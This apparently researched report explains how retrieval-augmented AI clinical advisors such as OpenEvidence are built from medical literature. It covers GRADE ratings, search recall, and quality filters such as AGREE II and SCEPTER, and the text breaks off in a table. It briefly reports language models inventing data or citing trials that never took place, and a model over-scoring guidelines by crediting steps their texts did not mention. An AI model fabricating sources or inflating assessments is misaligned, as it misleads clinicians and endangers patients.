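# Errors, omissions and outdated advice in AI clinical advisors built from medical literature

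## How an AI clinical advisor is built from medical literature

An AI clinical advisor is a program that takes a clinician's question about patient care, typed in ordinary language, and returns a written answer with references. Many of these programs use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds relevant documents in a stored collection of papers and guidelines. A language model then writes the answer from those documents and from what it learned in training. The quality of the collection therefore limits the quality of the answer.

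A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. *From reviews to real-time* (Gavrilova and Galli, 2026), a paper on evidence in dentistry, gives two reasons not to rely on that learning alone. The model's knowledge stops at the date of its last training, and the model may invent data or cite trials that never took place. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a review of 251 studies, adds that a model alone has no access to a hospital's own guidelines. Connecting the model to a web search helps it find newer information, but Gavrilova and Galli argue that this does not ensure a systematic search or faithful citation. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as they describe it, works from a controlled collection of documents instead.

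OpenEvidence, a platform for US clinicians, is a prominent example. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early evaluations, describes it as RAG on curated sources with explicit citations. In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of its use. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues counted about 271 million questions from 952,008 verified US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the same period. The researchers used a language model to sort questions by purpose, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%, according to Gesund.at's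 *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). Clinicians also often asked about specialties other than their own, where they are less able to notice that an answer is out of date. Nonalgorithmic reports that such questions made up 88% of the total in emergency medicine, the highest share, and 35% in the specialty with the lowest.

The *JAMA* study describes only use, and did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company, as Jeannot points out in *OpenEvidence* (2026). Those ties would matter more if the paper had judged the quality of the answers. Jeannot also notes that most published evaluations of such tools concern diagnosis and exam questions, so the tools' reliability on treatments and doses remains largely unknown. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison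 School of Pharmacy, 2026) does report a dangerously high drug dose in an OpenEvidence answer. Research on medical RAG in general has a similar gap, as only 24 of the 251 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed addressed safety.

### Trial reports, reviews and guidelines

Such a collection includes trial reports, systematic reviews and guidelines. A trial report describes who took part in one experiment, which treatment each group received and what happened to them. A systematic review gathers the studies its authors can find on one question and assesses them together. Reviewers usually put the question in a form called PICO (population, intervention, comparison, outcome), which *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) sets out in detail. A guideline contains advice on care that a professional or public body gives after reviewing evidence. Each piece of advice is called a recommendation, and it specifies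 which patients it covers, under what conditions it applies and how strong it is.

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* illustrates the difference between a review and a guideline with blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A review can estimate how much the drugs reduce the risk of stroke. The panel that writes a guideline must also agree on which outcomes to consider and whether the drugs do more good than harm, and it may have to decide whether the benefit is worth the cost. A trial report that shows fewer strokes is therefore not enough to recommend the drugs, and an advisor that retrieves only trial reports leaves those judgments to the language model.

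The working group, which began in 2000, developed Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation (GRADE), the system that most guideline panels now treat as the standard. It has separate ratings for the evidence and the advice.

Certainty of evidence is the degree of confidence that the true effect lies within a given range or on one side of a given threshold. It has four levels. High certainty means that the true effect is very probably close to the estimate from the studies, and moderate certainty means that it is probably close but could differ substantially. Low certainty means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, and very low certainty means that it probably does. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's medical research council (NHMRC), reproduces these definitions. Panels rate each important outcome separately, so the evidence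 on a drug can have high certainty for its main benefit and low certainty for a rare harm.

*Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, a set of recommendations on inherited aortic disease, shows how a panel arrives at a level. Evidence from randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Observational evidence, from studies in which nobody assigned the treatment, starts at low. The panel then moves the rating down for serious concerns about:

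- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency between results
- indirectness, where the patients or treatments differ from those in the question
- imprecision, meaning wide margins of error
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished

It can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large or grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

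Panels rate each recommendation as strong or conditional (also called weak). Guyatt (2025) writes in *Core GRADE 7* that a recommendation is strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones and conditional when the balance is less clear. Either kind can be for or against a treatment. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, all or almost all people would choose what a strong recommendation advises, but with a weak one, it is essential that clinician and patient decide together.

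Low-certainty evidence normally leads to a conditional recommendation, but *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, a Brazilian guideline, notes that a panel may make a strong recommendation on weak evidence if the benefit is clear and the risk minimal, or if no safe alternative exists. A knowledge base that stores only the certainty of the evidence or only the strength of the recommendation, and infers the other, will get such cases wrong.

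Guidelines often show the strength of a recommendation in a word or two. In the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, "clinicians should" marks a strong recommendation and "clinicians can consider" a conditional one. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* uses "we recommend" and "we suggest" for the same distinction. Software that paraphrases "can consider" as "should" changes the medical advice, even if it keeps every drug name and dose the same.

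In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched a feature that uses the GRADE framework to grade its sources (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). GRADE itself rates the whole body of evidence for an outcome, so a grade on a single paper would be a different kind of judgment.

### From search to answer

Gavrilova and Galli follow one question through such a system. A dentist planning a ridge preservation, a procedure that limits jawbone loss after a tooth extraction, asks whether adding hyaluronic acid improves soft-tissue healing in the early weeks compared with standard care. The system's builders have completed four stages before the dentist enters the question. The system then retrieves information and writes an answer.

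| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | Search terms for a topic | The corpus, a set of candidate documents |
| Quality filter | The corpus | The documents worth keeping |
| Extraction | Files of those documents | Clean text, results and recommendations, with their sources |
| Indexing | The extracted text | A knowledge base of searchable excerpts |
| Retrieval | The dentist's question | The few excerpts closest to it |
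| Written answer | The question and those excerpts | A recommendation with references |

Gavrilova and Galli say that RAG still depends on conventional database searching to define the corpus, and that a single missed keyword can exclude crucial studies. For the dentist's question, a search for "hyaluronic acid" and "ridge preservation" could miss a trial whose authors wrote "hyaluronan" and "extraction socket". *PHO-Agents* describes a system for predicting health outcomes such as kidney injury. Its builders searched PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's literature database, with Boolean queries (terms joined by AND and OR). They took the usual precaution of combining free text with MeSH, PubMed's standardized subject headings.

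Builders then filter the sources for quality. The *PHO-Agents* team had experts in the field screen the articles. Other builders filter by publisher. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a knowledge base of 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, dated 2012 to 2024, from the American and European cardiology societies. This filter keeps out weak papers, but it also excludes any good trial that the societies have not yet incorporated into their guidance. Scientific literature is the most common material overall. Of the studies in Yang and colleagues' review, 90 used it and 68 used guidelines.

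Extraction turns files into usable text. The useful content of a hyaluronic acid trial would include each group's healing scores, when the dentists measured them, and who the patients were. For a guideline, it would be the recommendation with its conditions and strength. Some builders extract much less. For example, the *PHO-Agents* corpus of research papers holds only titles and abstracts, so it omits any side effect that appears only in a table of the full paper. The builders of *CDTD-Agent*, a diabetes system, used rules to clean their documents and kept the source type, title, section and citation with each piece of text. Without such labels, a later reader could not tell a guideline's recommendation from a sentence in its background chapter.

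Indexing starts with cutting the text into excerpts. The cardiology system used excerpts of at most 500 tokens (words or parts of words), with a 20% overlap so that a sentence at a boundary was more likely to stay whole. A second program converts each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning; in *CDTD-Agent* the list has 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a question about soft-tissue healing can lead to a paper that uses the term "mucosal repair", provided the paper is in the collection.

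When the dentist asks a question, the system converts it into an embedding too and looks for the excerpts with the nearest embeddings. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. A keyword search can run alongside to catch exact terms, such as drug names, which a search by meaning may confuse with similar terms. The amount of text passed to the model varies widely between systems. The system in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* passes on 20 excerpts of up to about 2,048 tokens each. The one in *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, built from rheumatology guidelines, fetches three paragraphs and then reorders them by relevance, so a paragraph ranked fourth in the initial search never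 reaches the model.

Finally, the system puts the excerpts and the question into one prompt and instructs the language model to answer only from the excerpts and to cite each one. In Gavrilova and Galli's example, the answer is that hyaluronic acid is linked to better healing in the first two to four weeks, but that long-term results are inconsistent. They wrote this answer, with placeholder references, to show the format, and their framework has not yet been tested in practice. The model may also misinterpret the excerpts even when instructed to use only them. Jeannot reports that the editorial accompanying the *JAMA* study warned that a reference does not ensure that the source is interpreted correctly or applied correctly to the patient.

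### How losses multiply

A passage that the dentist needs must survive every stage before the model can use it. Suppose the search finds 90% of the needed documents, the filter keeps 95% of those, extraction preserves the needed passage in 90% of what remains, and retrieval returns 80% of the passages that got that far. The figures are illustrative, not measurements. The share that reaches the model is

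0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.6156,

or about 62%. Out of 1,000 needed passages, 900 are left after the search, 855 after the filter, about 770 after extraction and about 616 after retrieval. No single stage looks alarming, yet more than a third of the passages have gone.

Multiplying the rates is valid only because each rate is conditional on the stage before. The 80% for retrieval refers to passages that are already in the knowledge base. Engineers also tend to test retrieval this way, using questions whose answers they know are there, so the test cannot detect the 23% of passages lost earlier. Perfect retrieval would raise the total only to 77%.

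The chance that a whole answer has the passages it needs can be higher or lower than 62%. If losses are independent, an answer that needs two passages, such as one on a drug's benefit and one on its danger in kidney disease, gets both only 38% of the time. An answer that could rely on either of two papers gets at least one 85% of the time. In practice, losses are seldom independent, because a search that misses one paper with an unusual term will tend to miss another that shares it. If a recommendation appears in only one guideline, no other document can supply it when that passage is missed.

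### Wrong, missing and outdated statements

These percentages measure only how much material is lost. The index can also take in unreliable material, and advice that was correct when indexed can become outdated.

A wrong statement may come from the paper itself, if its authors made a mistake or made up the data. It may also come from processing, for example when software misreads a table and gives the hyaluronic acid group the control group's healing score. In both cases the model repeats the error and cites a real paper. A dentist who opens that paper will see that the table was misread, but made-up data will look the same there as in the answer.

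Readers cannot tell from an answer that a statement is missing. If the search never found the one trial in which hyaluronic acid made no difference, the remaining excerpts agree with one another and the answer reads as settled. Checking every reference does not help, because the answer does not cite the missing trial. To find the gap, somebody needs a list of what the knowledge base should contain, made independently of the system.

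Other statements were correct when written but are now outdated. Such a statement can be an exact excerpt from a genuine guideline, and the panel may have made it a strong recommendation. Gavrilova and Galli value RAG because a reader can check each claim against its source passage. This protects against claims the model invented, but it doesn't catch outdated recommendations, because they still match their source.

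The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*, for example, is still online, with a notice in its "About" section that the GRADE Book, available since 2024, is replacing it. An excerpt from the chapter on diagnostic tests would not include that notice. A collection that spans 2012 to 2024, like the cardiology one, can also hold an old guideline whose successor came out years ago. Adding the successor fixes the omission, but retrieval may still return the old version, alone or with the new one, unless somebody removes or labels it.

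## Searching databases and what the search misses

The worked example above assumed that the database search finds 90% of the needed documents. Measured values range from 4% to about 84% and depend heavily on the wording of the query.

### How a query selects documents

To write a Boolean query, the searcher splits the question into concepts, lists synonyms for each concept, joins the synonyms with OR and then joins the concepts with AND. For the dentist's question about hyaluronic acid after a tooth extraction, a PubMed query might read:

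```
(Hyaluronic Acid[mh] OR hyaluronic acid[tiab] OR hyaluronan[tiab])
AND (Tooth Socket[mh] OR ridge preservation[tiab] OR extraction socket*[tiab])
AND randomized controlled trial[pt]
AND english[la]
```

The tag [tiab] restricts a term to titles and abstracts, and [mh] to MeSH subject headings. The asterisk allows any ending, so "socket*" also matches "sockets". The last two lines filter the results by study type and language.

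Synonyms joined with OR can only add documents to a search, and conditions joined with AND can only remove them. A query that omits "hyaluronan" can find a trial that uses only that word if PubMed has given the trial the heading "Hyaluronic Acid", but will otherwise miss it. The study filter removes all guidelines and any trial that PubMed has not labelled as randomized. The language filter removes a Brazilian trial written in Portuguese, even if it has an English abstract and more patients than all the others.

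Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoBool*, a study of automatic query writing, that double quotation marks and field tags switch off PubMed's automatic term mapping, which adds related terms to a plain search. A heavily tagged query therefore matches only the synonyms its author thought of.

A program then sends the query to PubMed, receives a list of article numbers and downloads the records. PubMed tries to run even imperfect queries, so a mistake may produce the wrong documents instead of an error message. Wang and colleagues reject a query if its brackets do not match or if it returns either no documents or at least 200,000.

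### What each source holds

| Source | What it holds | What is missing or hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Citations, usually with abstracts | Full text, and guidelines that appeared only on an issuer's website |
| PubMed Central | Full text of papers that are free to read | Most papers from subscription journals |
| Embase | Citations from more journals than MEDLINE, the part of PubMed with subject headings | Free access |
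| Cochrane Library | Cochrane's systematic reviews and a register of trials | A direct interface for programs |
| Guideline issuers' sites | The issuer's own guidelines, including those that no journal published | A common format, and sometimes access for non-members |

PubMed has about 38 million citations, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025). PubMed Central has more than 7.5 million papers, according to *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Paywalls explain only part of this roughly fivefold difference. Many other papers are free on publishers' sites, but a program cannot collect them from one place.

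Permission to read a paper does not always include permission to reuse it. Guan and colleagues searched for guidelines in PubMed Central, which groups papers by licence, and collected 23,195 papers. Of these, 13,002 (56%) were in the group that allows commercial use. A company building a clinical advisor may have to leave out the rest or negotiate with the publishers.

Embase costs money, and how much it helps depends on what the builder is looking for. To find systematic reviews, *The optimal approach for retrieving systematic reviews* recommends searching MEDLINE and Epistemonikos, a database of reviews, and checking reference lists. Its results did not justify replacing MEDLINE with Embase. Checking reference lists does not replace a database search, however. In a simulation reported in *Automated citation searching in systematic review production*, software that followed citations found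 a median of only 36% of the studies that the reviews had included.

### Guidelines outside PubMed

Guidelines are harder to find than trials, because many issuers publish them only on their own websites. *Developing prehospital clinical practice guidelines for resource limited settings* (McCaul, de Waal and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for guidance that South African ambulance crews could use. Of the 276 guidelines the team included, only three came from PubMed. Most of the others came from guideline repositories, issuers such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), or Google. PubMed's coverage could be higher than this 1%, because some of the guidelines the team found elsewhere may also have had a PubMed record.

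Reviews of other topics found a smaller gap. *Information about the natural history of acute infections* drew 59 of its 82 guidelines from databases and the other 23 (28%) from issuers' websites and the library of the Guidelines International Network. Some of the 59 came from Trip, a medical search engine that collects from repositories and professional associations, so PubMed's share may be lower. *Screening for osteoporosis* drew 12 of its 33 guidelines (36%) from outside the databases.

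A builder who uses only repositories and society websites will miss guidelines too. Trip relied on those sources until 2021, when it began to search PubMed for national guidelines from countries such as Japan, Poland and Brazil. Trip Database's *guidelines an exciting update* (2021) reports that the first round added just under 1,000 guidelines. An "English only" limit would exclude any of these written in another language.

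Central directories can also be incomplete. *The international HTA database returned incomplete search results for NICE technology appraisals* compared one such directory with NICE's own site for 20 of NICE's treatment assessments and found some missing from the directory. A builder who wants everything from one issuer should therefore start with that issuer's own list and check the corpus against it. This does not work for every issuer, because some professional associations keep their guidelines behind membership paywalls, as *A protocol for a systematic review of clinical practice guidelines* notes.

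### Subject headings arrive sooner but contain errors

A search by subject heading finds a paper only after PubMed has assigned the heading. This used to take months. Most articles now receive their headings within one business day, according to *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026). The US National Library of Medicine sped this up by automating the work, and since 2024 it has used a neural network called MTIX. People still review about a third of the articles.

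The software makes mistakes that a trained indexer would probably avoid. It wrongly gave the heading for the apple tree to 135 of 1,705 records (8%), where "apple" was a figure of speech or part of a name. That error will not harm a patient, but the same software assigns the labels for study type, sex and species that search filters depend on. Giustini and colleagues report that Cochrane's filter for human studies may work less well on records from 2019 to 2024. Pharmacists have also complained that the software misses concepts in their literature. MeSH itself has only 26 terms specific to pharmacy, compared with 145 for dentistry.

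Librarians therefore recommend retesting old filters and adding free-text synonyms to every heading. In the hyaluronic acid query, the [tiab] terms can still find a trial that has the wrong heading, but the study filter may then remove it. A cautious builder also runs the query without that filter and checks which papers it removed.

### Queries written by language models

In one study reviewed in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, people took 644 minutes to design their searches, while AI tools took between 5 and 57. But across three studies, the tools found between 4% and 32% of the relevant papers, averaging 13%.

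Such averages depend partly on how the researchers ran the models. In *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025), Wang, Scells and colleagues repeated two earlier studies that had used the same prompts but reached very different results. One was their own, from 2023, and the other was *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024), by Staudinger and colleagues. All three used a test set of about 70 review topics with known relevant papers. The table gives the results for one prompt, which included an example of a good query.

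| Who wrote the query | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% | 2% |
| ChatGPT, 2023 study | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, Staudinger and colleagues | 14% | 28% |
| The same GPT-3.5 version, Wang and colleagues | 51% | 11% |

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the fact that the 2024 study did not check whether its queries were valid. Many of them retrieved nothing. In the 2025 study, the model wrote a new query whenever one failed, up to 20 times. A builder who lets a model write queries without this check could end up with no documents on a topic and not notice.

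Newer models did better in the *AutoBool* tests, which used 1,000 reviews published after November 2024 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 25% to 44% of the relevant papers, depending on the prompt, and o3 found 52% to 69%. OpenAI has since replaced both, so current models can probably do better.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write PubMed queries, giving it a higher reward the more relevant papers a query found. Its average recall was 70%, with about 730 documents retrieved per topic. On the older test set, it came within 1% of the experts' recall while retrieving 17 times fewer documents, but it still trailed them on a second set. Recall also varied widely between queries, and only 47% of them found more than four-fifths of the relevant papers.

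Tziakouri and Menolascina already use a similar system, DeepRetrieval, in a clinical advisor that recommends medical scans. It searches PubMed when the advisor finds no matching guideline. They write that it raises recall to 65%, from 25% with an earlier system. These figures match those in *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 65.07% against 24.68% for LEADS, the system described in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*. In the same test, GPT-4o reached at most 20%, and typing the original question into PubMed gave 10%.

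In this comparison, Jiang and colleagues count a paper as found if it is among the first 3,000 results. One of their example questions, about pain relief after childbirth, has three relevant papers, so a search could score 100% and still return 2,997 papers the builder does not want. Even with 3,000 results allowed, the system misses more than a third of the relevant papers. Replacing the assumed 90% in the worked example with 65% lowers the share of needed passages that reaches the model from 62% to 44%.

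All these tests treat the studies cited in published reviews as the correct answers, so they cannot credit a model for finding a relevant paper that the reviewers missed. They also include no guidelines from issuers' websites. Some search tools have had no such test. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, 2026) examined 14 papers on literature search with language models, four of which reported no formal measurement of retrieval.

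A model can also write a different query each time it receives the same question. Saving the query, the date and the list of results lets another person repeat the search without the model.

### Searches that let in too much

Experts accept a search precision of 2% because people will read the results and discard the irrelevant 98%. A builder of an AI advisor who indexes everything the search returns would store 49 irrelevant documents for each relevant one.

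A very simple search can fail in the same way. Guan and colleagues searched PubMed Central for guidelines to test how well language models keep up with changing advice. Their program accepted any paper with the word "guideline" in its title or article-type tag, which produced the 23,195 papers mentioned above. They chose a loose rule on purpose, to avoid missing guidelines, and they acknowledge that it let in many papers of other kinds. One was "Tuberculosis in childhood: a systematic review of national and international guidelines", which compares advice from many bodies, some of it possibly old or contradictory. An advisor that treated this paper as a guideline could present any of that advice as a current recommendation.

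The researchers then used a language model to read each text and keep only guidance issued by a professional society. They looked for earlier versions of each guideline and ended with 3,411 series. Genuine guidelines with no earlier version also dropped out, so the difference between 23,195 and 3,411 does not measure how many papers were wrongly included.

The same keyword can also miss guidelines. Panels often publish them under titles such as "consensus recommendations" or "position statement", which the rule would catch only if the journal had set the right tag. PubMed's own label, "practice guideline", covers only guidelines published in journals, as Chang, Luo and colleagues explain in *Sensitivity and precision of ‘practice guideline[pt]’ in PubMed*. Builders get better results by searching broadly and then checking each document before they judge its quality.

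### Estimating what the search missed

A searcher can estimate recall by collecting papers that are known to be relevant and counting how many the search finds. The papers can come from published reviews or from specialists, but the searcher must not have used them to write the query. If the search finds 27 of 30 known papers, the estimate is 90%. With so few papers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The estimate also tends to be too high, because specialists often remember the well-known papers that any search would find.

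A search query is worth testing even when a professional wrote it. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* compared searches by three librarians, two of whom used a tool that counts frequent words in relevant papers. For one review, the conventional search found 58% of the included studies, while the two searches that used the tool found 84% and 39%.

A builder can work out what to fix by checking whether the database contains each missed paper. In *Optimizing the literature search*, researchers looked for each reference in the database by title, then with other spellings, then by journal, volume and page. If the paper is there, the query needs another synonym or one fewer filter; otherwise, the builder needs another database.

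Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, does not require a list of known papers. It compares two separate searches. Suppose the first finds 80 relevant papers, the second finds 70, and 56 papers appear in both. The second search found 56 of the first search's 80 papers, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all relevant papers, its own 70 papers imply a total of 100. In general,

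estimated total = (first search × second search) ÷ papers in both = (80 × 70) ÷ 56 = 100.

Together the searches found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different papers, so the estimate is that six are missing.

This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a paper found by the first is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Searches of PubMed and Embase aren't independent, because the two databases cover many of the same journals. A searcher also tends to use the same synonyms in both, so both searches may miss a trial report that uses the term "hyaluronan". The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, and the estimated total is too low.

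Suppose another 20 relevant documents are on the websites of societies that neither database covers. The two searches still find 80 and 70 papers, with 56 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 100. The true total is 120, so the searches found 78% of the documents instead of 94%. Searching a third database with the same coverage would not reveal the gap, but checking the results against the societies' own lists of guidelines would.

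## Choosing sources by quality

A search broad enough to find most of the relevant documents also returns many that a clinical advisor should not use. Builders rarely have time to read every document closely, so they filter by study design, publisher or reputation, or ask a language model to score the documents. Every filter lets some weak documents through and removes some good ones.

| Filter | What it measures | What it can wrongly admit | What it can wrongly reject |
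|---|---|---|---|
| Publication type or evidence hierarchy | The design of a study | Badly run trials | Observational studies of rare harms |
| AGREE II | The way a panel developed and reported a guideline | Well-documented guidelines with poor or old advice | Sound guidelines with thin documentation |
| Journal and citation counts | Attention from other researchers | Old papers with many citations | New papers, and guidelines outside journals |
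| List of approved sites | The identity of the publisher | Old pages on a trusted site | Good evidence from anyone else |
| Score from a language model | The impression a text makes on the model | Well-written abstracts of flawed studies | Sound studies with brief abstracts |

### Publication type and the evidence hierarchy

An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how well they protect against bias. *Med-R³* (2025), which describes a method for training models to reason from retrieved medical documents, uses a language model to sort each document into one of six levels. Systematic reviews and meta-analyses (which combine the results of several studies) are at the top, followed by randomized trials, cohort studies, case-control studies, and case reports. Background information and expert opinion share the lowest level. The hierarchy has no level for guidelines, so the model must place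 a national guideline with either systematic reviews or expert opinion, and it might place two similar guidelines at different levels.

A study's design also reveals little about how well the researchers carried it out. A randomized trial that lost track of half its patients has the same label as a careful one. For rare harms, the hierarchy can even rank the less informative evidence higher. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 500 people has only about a 5% chance of including a single case. The first evidence will probably be case reports, which a strict filter removes.

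*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines the hierarchy with other checks. The system gives each paper one to seven points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then assesses the methods, including randomization and blinding, and marks whether the paper supports or opposes each possible answer. The system also calculates how much each paper adds to the disagreement about an answer. A paper that adds a lot passes the check for that answer only if its reliability score is high enough.

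Excluding papers that disagree with the majority can remove a study that is correct. If nine papers support an answer and one opposes it, dropping the one leaves no sign of disagreement, even though it may be the only paper to report a harm or the first to show that the other nine are out of date.

The team tested the system with four small models on exam questions, retrieving 15 papers per question from about four million in PubMed. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered 44.0% of one question set correctly with the filtered papers and 38.7% with no papers. When the system chose papers only by their similarity to the question, the score fell to 32.6%. Two of the other three models also did worse on that set with papers chosen this way than with no papers.

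The benefit of the filter itself is less certain. The paper compares the best of four results for each retrieval method with a single result without papers. For two of the models, the gain over using no papers on that set was less than three percentage points. With only 300 questions, differences that small could be due to chance.

### Appraising guidelines with AGREE II

AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation) is the most widely used tool for judging guidelines. Appraisers score 23 items from 1 to 7. The items belong to six domains: the guideline's scope, the involvement of stakeholders such as patients, the rigour of the methods, the clarity of the advice, its applicability in practice, and the panel's editorial independence. Each domain score is a percentage of the possible range. Editorial independence has two items, for example, so the scores of four appraisers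 add up to between 8 and 56. A total of 44 gives

(44 − 8) ÷ (56 − 8) = 75%.

AGREE II sets no pass mark because the importance of each domain depends on the purpose (AGREE Trust, *AGREE II Instrument*), so users set their own. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, required at least 60% in each of the five domains other than applicability. *Quality of osteoporosis management guidelines produced in China* selected guidelines that scored at least 50% in any three domains. A guideline with 55% in every domain would meet only the second standard.

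Appraisers can also disagree widely. In the study by Mao and colleagues, four people scored 227 rehabilitation guidelines. Their agreement ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 depending on the domain, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The team then wrote a workbook with examples of high and low scores for each item, and agreement rose to between 0.84 and 0.92. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since the same people had already scored the guidelines in earlier rounds.

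A full appraisal of a guideline takes two to four trained people about an hour and a half each, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool*. At that rate, appraising the 109 guidelines and consensus documents in the cardiology knowledge base described earlier would take 327 to 654 hours of work. The researchers also had GPT-4o score 28 guidelines, which took about three minutes each. Its scores averaged 12.5 percentage points higher than people's, and its score for a single domain was typically between 31 points below theirs and 56 points above.

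*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes a second comparison, in which a model's average scores were 22 to 60 points too high in every domain. Models tended to credit panels with steps the text did not mention, especially in stakeholder involvement. If a model did the scoring, a pass mark based on human scores would admit too many guidelines. Giving the model the workbook helps, but in tests by Mao and colleagues it raised DeepSeek-R1's agreement with people only from 0.61 to 0.71.

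Even an accurate AGREE II score mainly concerns a guideline's method. *Clinical practice guidelines for the care of people experiencing chronic primary pain* points out that the score does not show whether the recommendations are credible. A companion tool, AGREE-REX, assesses the recommendations themselves. *Assessment of the quality of recommendations from 161 clinical practice guidelines* (Florez, Brouwers and colleagues, 2020) used it and found room for improvement. The ten Chinese osteoporosis guidelines that passed the AGREE II test had a median AGREE-REX score of 56%, and the lowest score was 26%.

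A guideline that scored 90% on AGREE II in 2014 also keeps that score after its issuer replaces it, so a builder needs a separate check for newer versions.

### Citation counts and approved publishers

Citation counts favour older papers, because citations accumulate. If a guideline from 2013 has 1,300 citations and its 2025 replacement has 60, a filter that ranks by citations would put the outdated version first. Dividing by age doesn't help in this case, since the old guideline still has about 100 citations a year and the new one 60. Citations can also come from critics, and papers can keep collecting them after a retraction.

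A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent articles. A few heavily cited papers can raise that average, so it is a poor guide to any single article. A filter based on it would also reject good trials in small specialist journals and every guideline published only on its issuer's website.

A list of approved publishers avoids the bias towards old papers but depends on publishers having consistent standards, which even well-known societies may not have. *Quality appraisal of clinical practice guidelines for fertility preservation* used AGREE-REX to compare advice for patients with breast cancer. The European Society for Medical Oncology's guideline scored 96%, and the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology's scored 21%.

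Such a list can also remove most of a collection. For *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only 841 of 37,970 guideline documents, or about 2%. They accepted only US sources, because advice differs between countries, and 607 of the 841 came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This may suit a US advisor, but a British one would lose all of NICE's guidance. The team also had a language model record each guideline's disease or drug and its target patients, and kept only the newest of any that matched. Under this rule, a new guideline on vaccinating adults against hepatitis B could displace an older one on treating adults who have it.

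### How SCEPTER scores and selects claims

*Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, a program that filters individual claims instead of whole documents. After a clinician enters a description of a patient, a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, proposes three hypotheses about the causes or treatment and writes three PubMed queries for each. The program ranks the papers by how closely their meaning matches the case, raises the scores of those from the last five years by 15%, and drops any that score below a threshold. The model then extracts claims from the remaining abstracts, such as "caffeine worsens sleep in anxious students".

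Each claim receives three scores between 0 and 1:

- Relevance is the model's estimate of how well the finding applies to the patient.
- Validity is the model's estimate of how sound the methods are, multiplied by a weight for the study design.
- Support depends on how many papers the search found for the hypothesis, with extra credit for recent ones.

The design weights run from 1.00 for a meta-analysis and 0.90 for a randomized trial down to 0.35 for a case report and 0.25 for expert opinion. If the model cannot identify the design, the weight is 0.60, so a study of unknown design can outrank a clearly described case report. Guidelines have no weight of their own here either, so a guideline could receive 0.25 as expert opinion or 0.60 as unclassified.

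For a hypothesis with *n* papers, *r* of them recent, the support score is

support = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + (*n* + 1.5*r*) ÷ 10).

The score is 0.79 with 20 papers, 12 of them recent, and 0.26 for a rare disease with two papers, one of them recent. The formula doesn't account for what the papers found, so a treatment gets as much support from twenty trials in which it failed as from twenty in which it worked.

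SCEPTER then selects the Pareto-optimal claims. A claim is Pareto-optimal if no other claim is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. Claims A and B below are Bâra and Oprea's example, and claim C is new to this report.

| Claim | Relevance | Validity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

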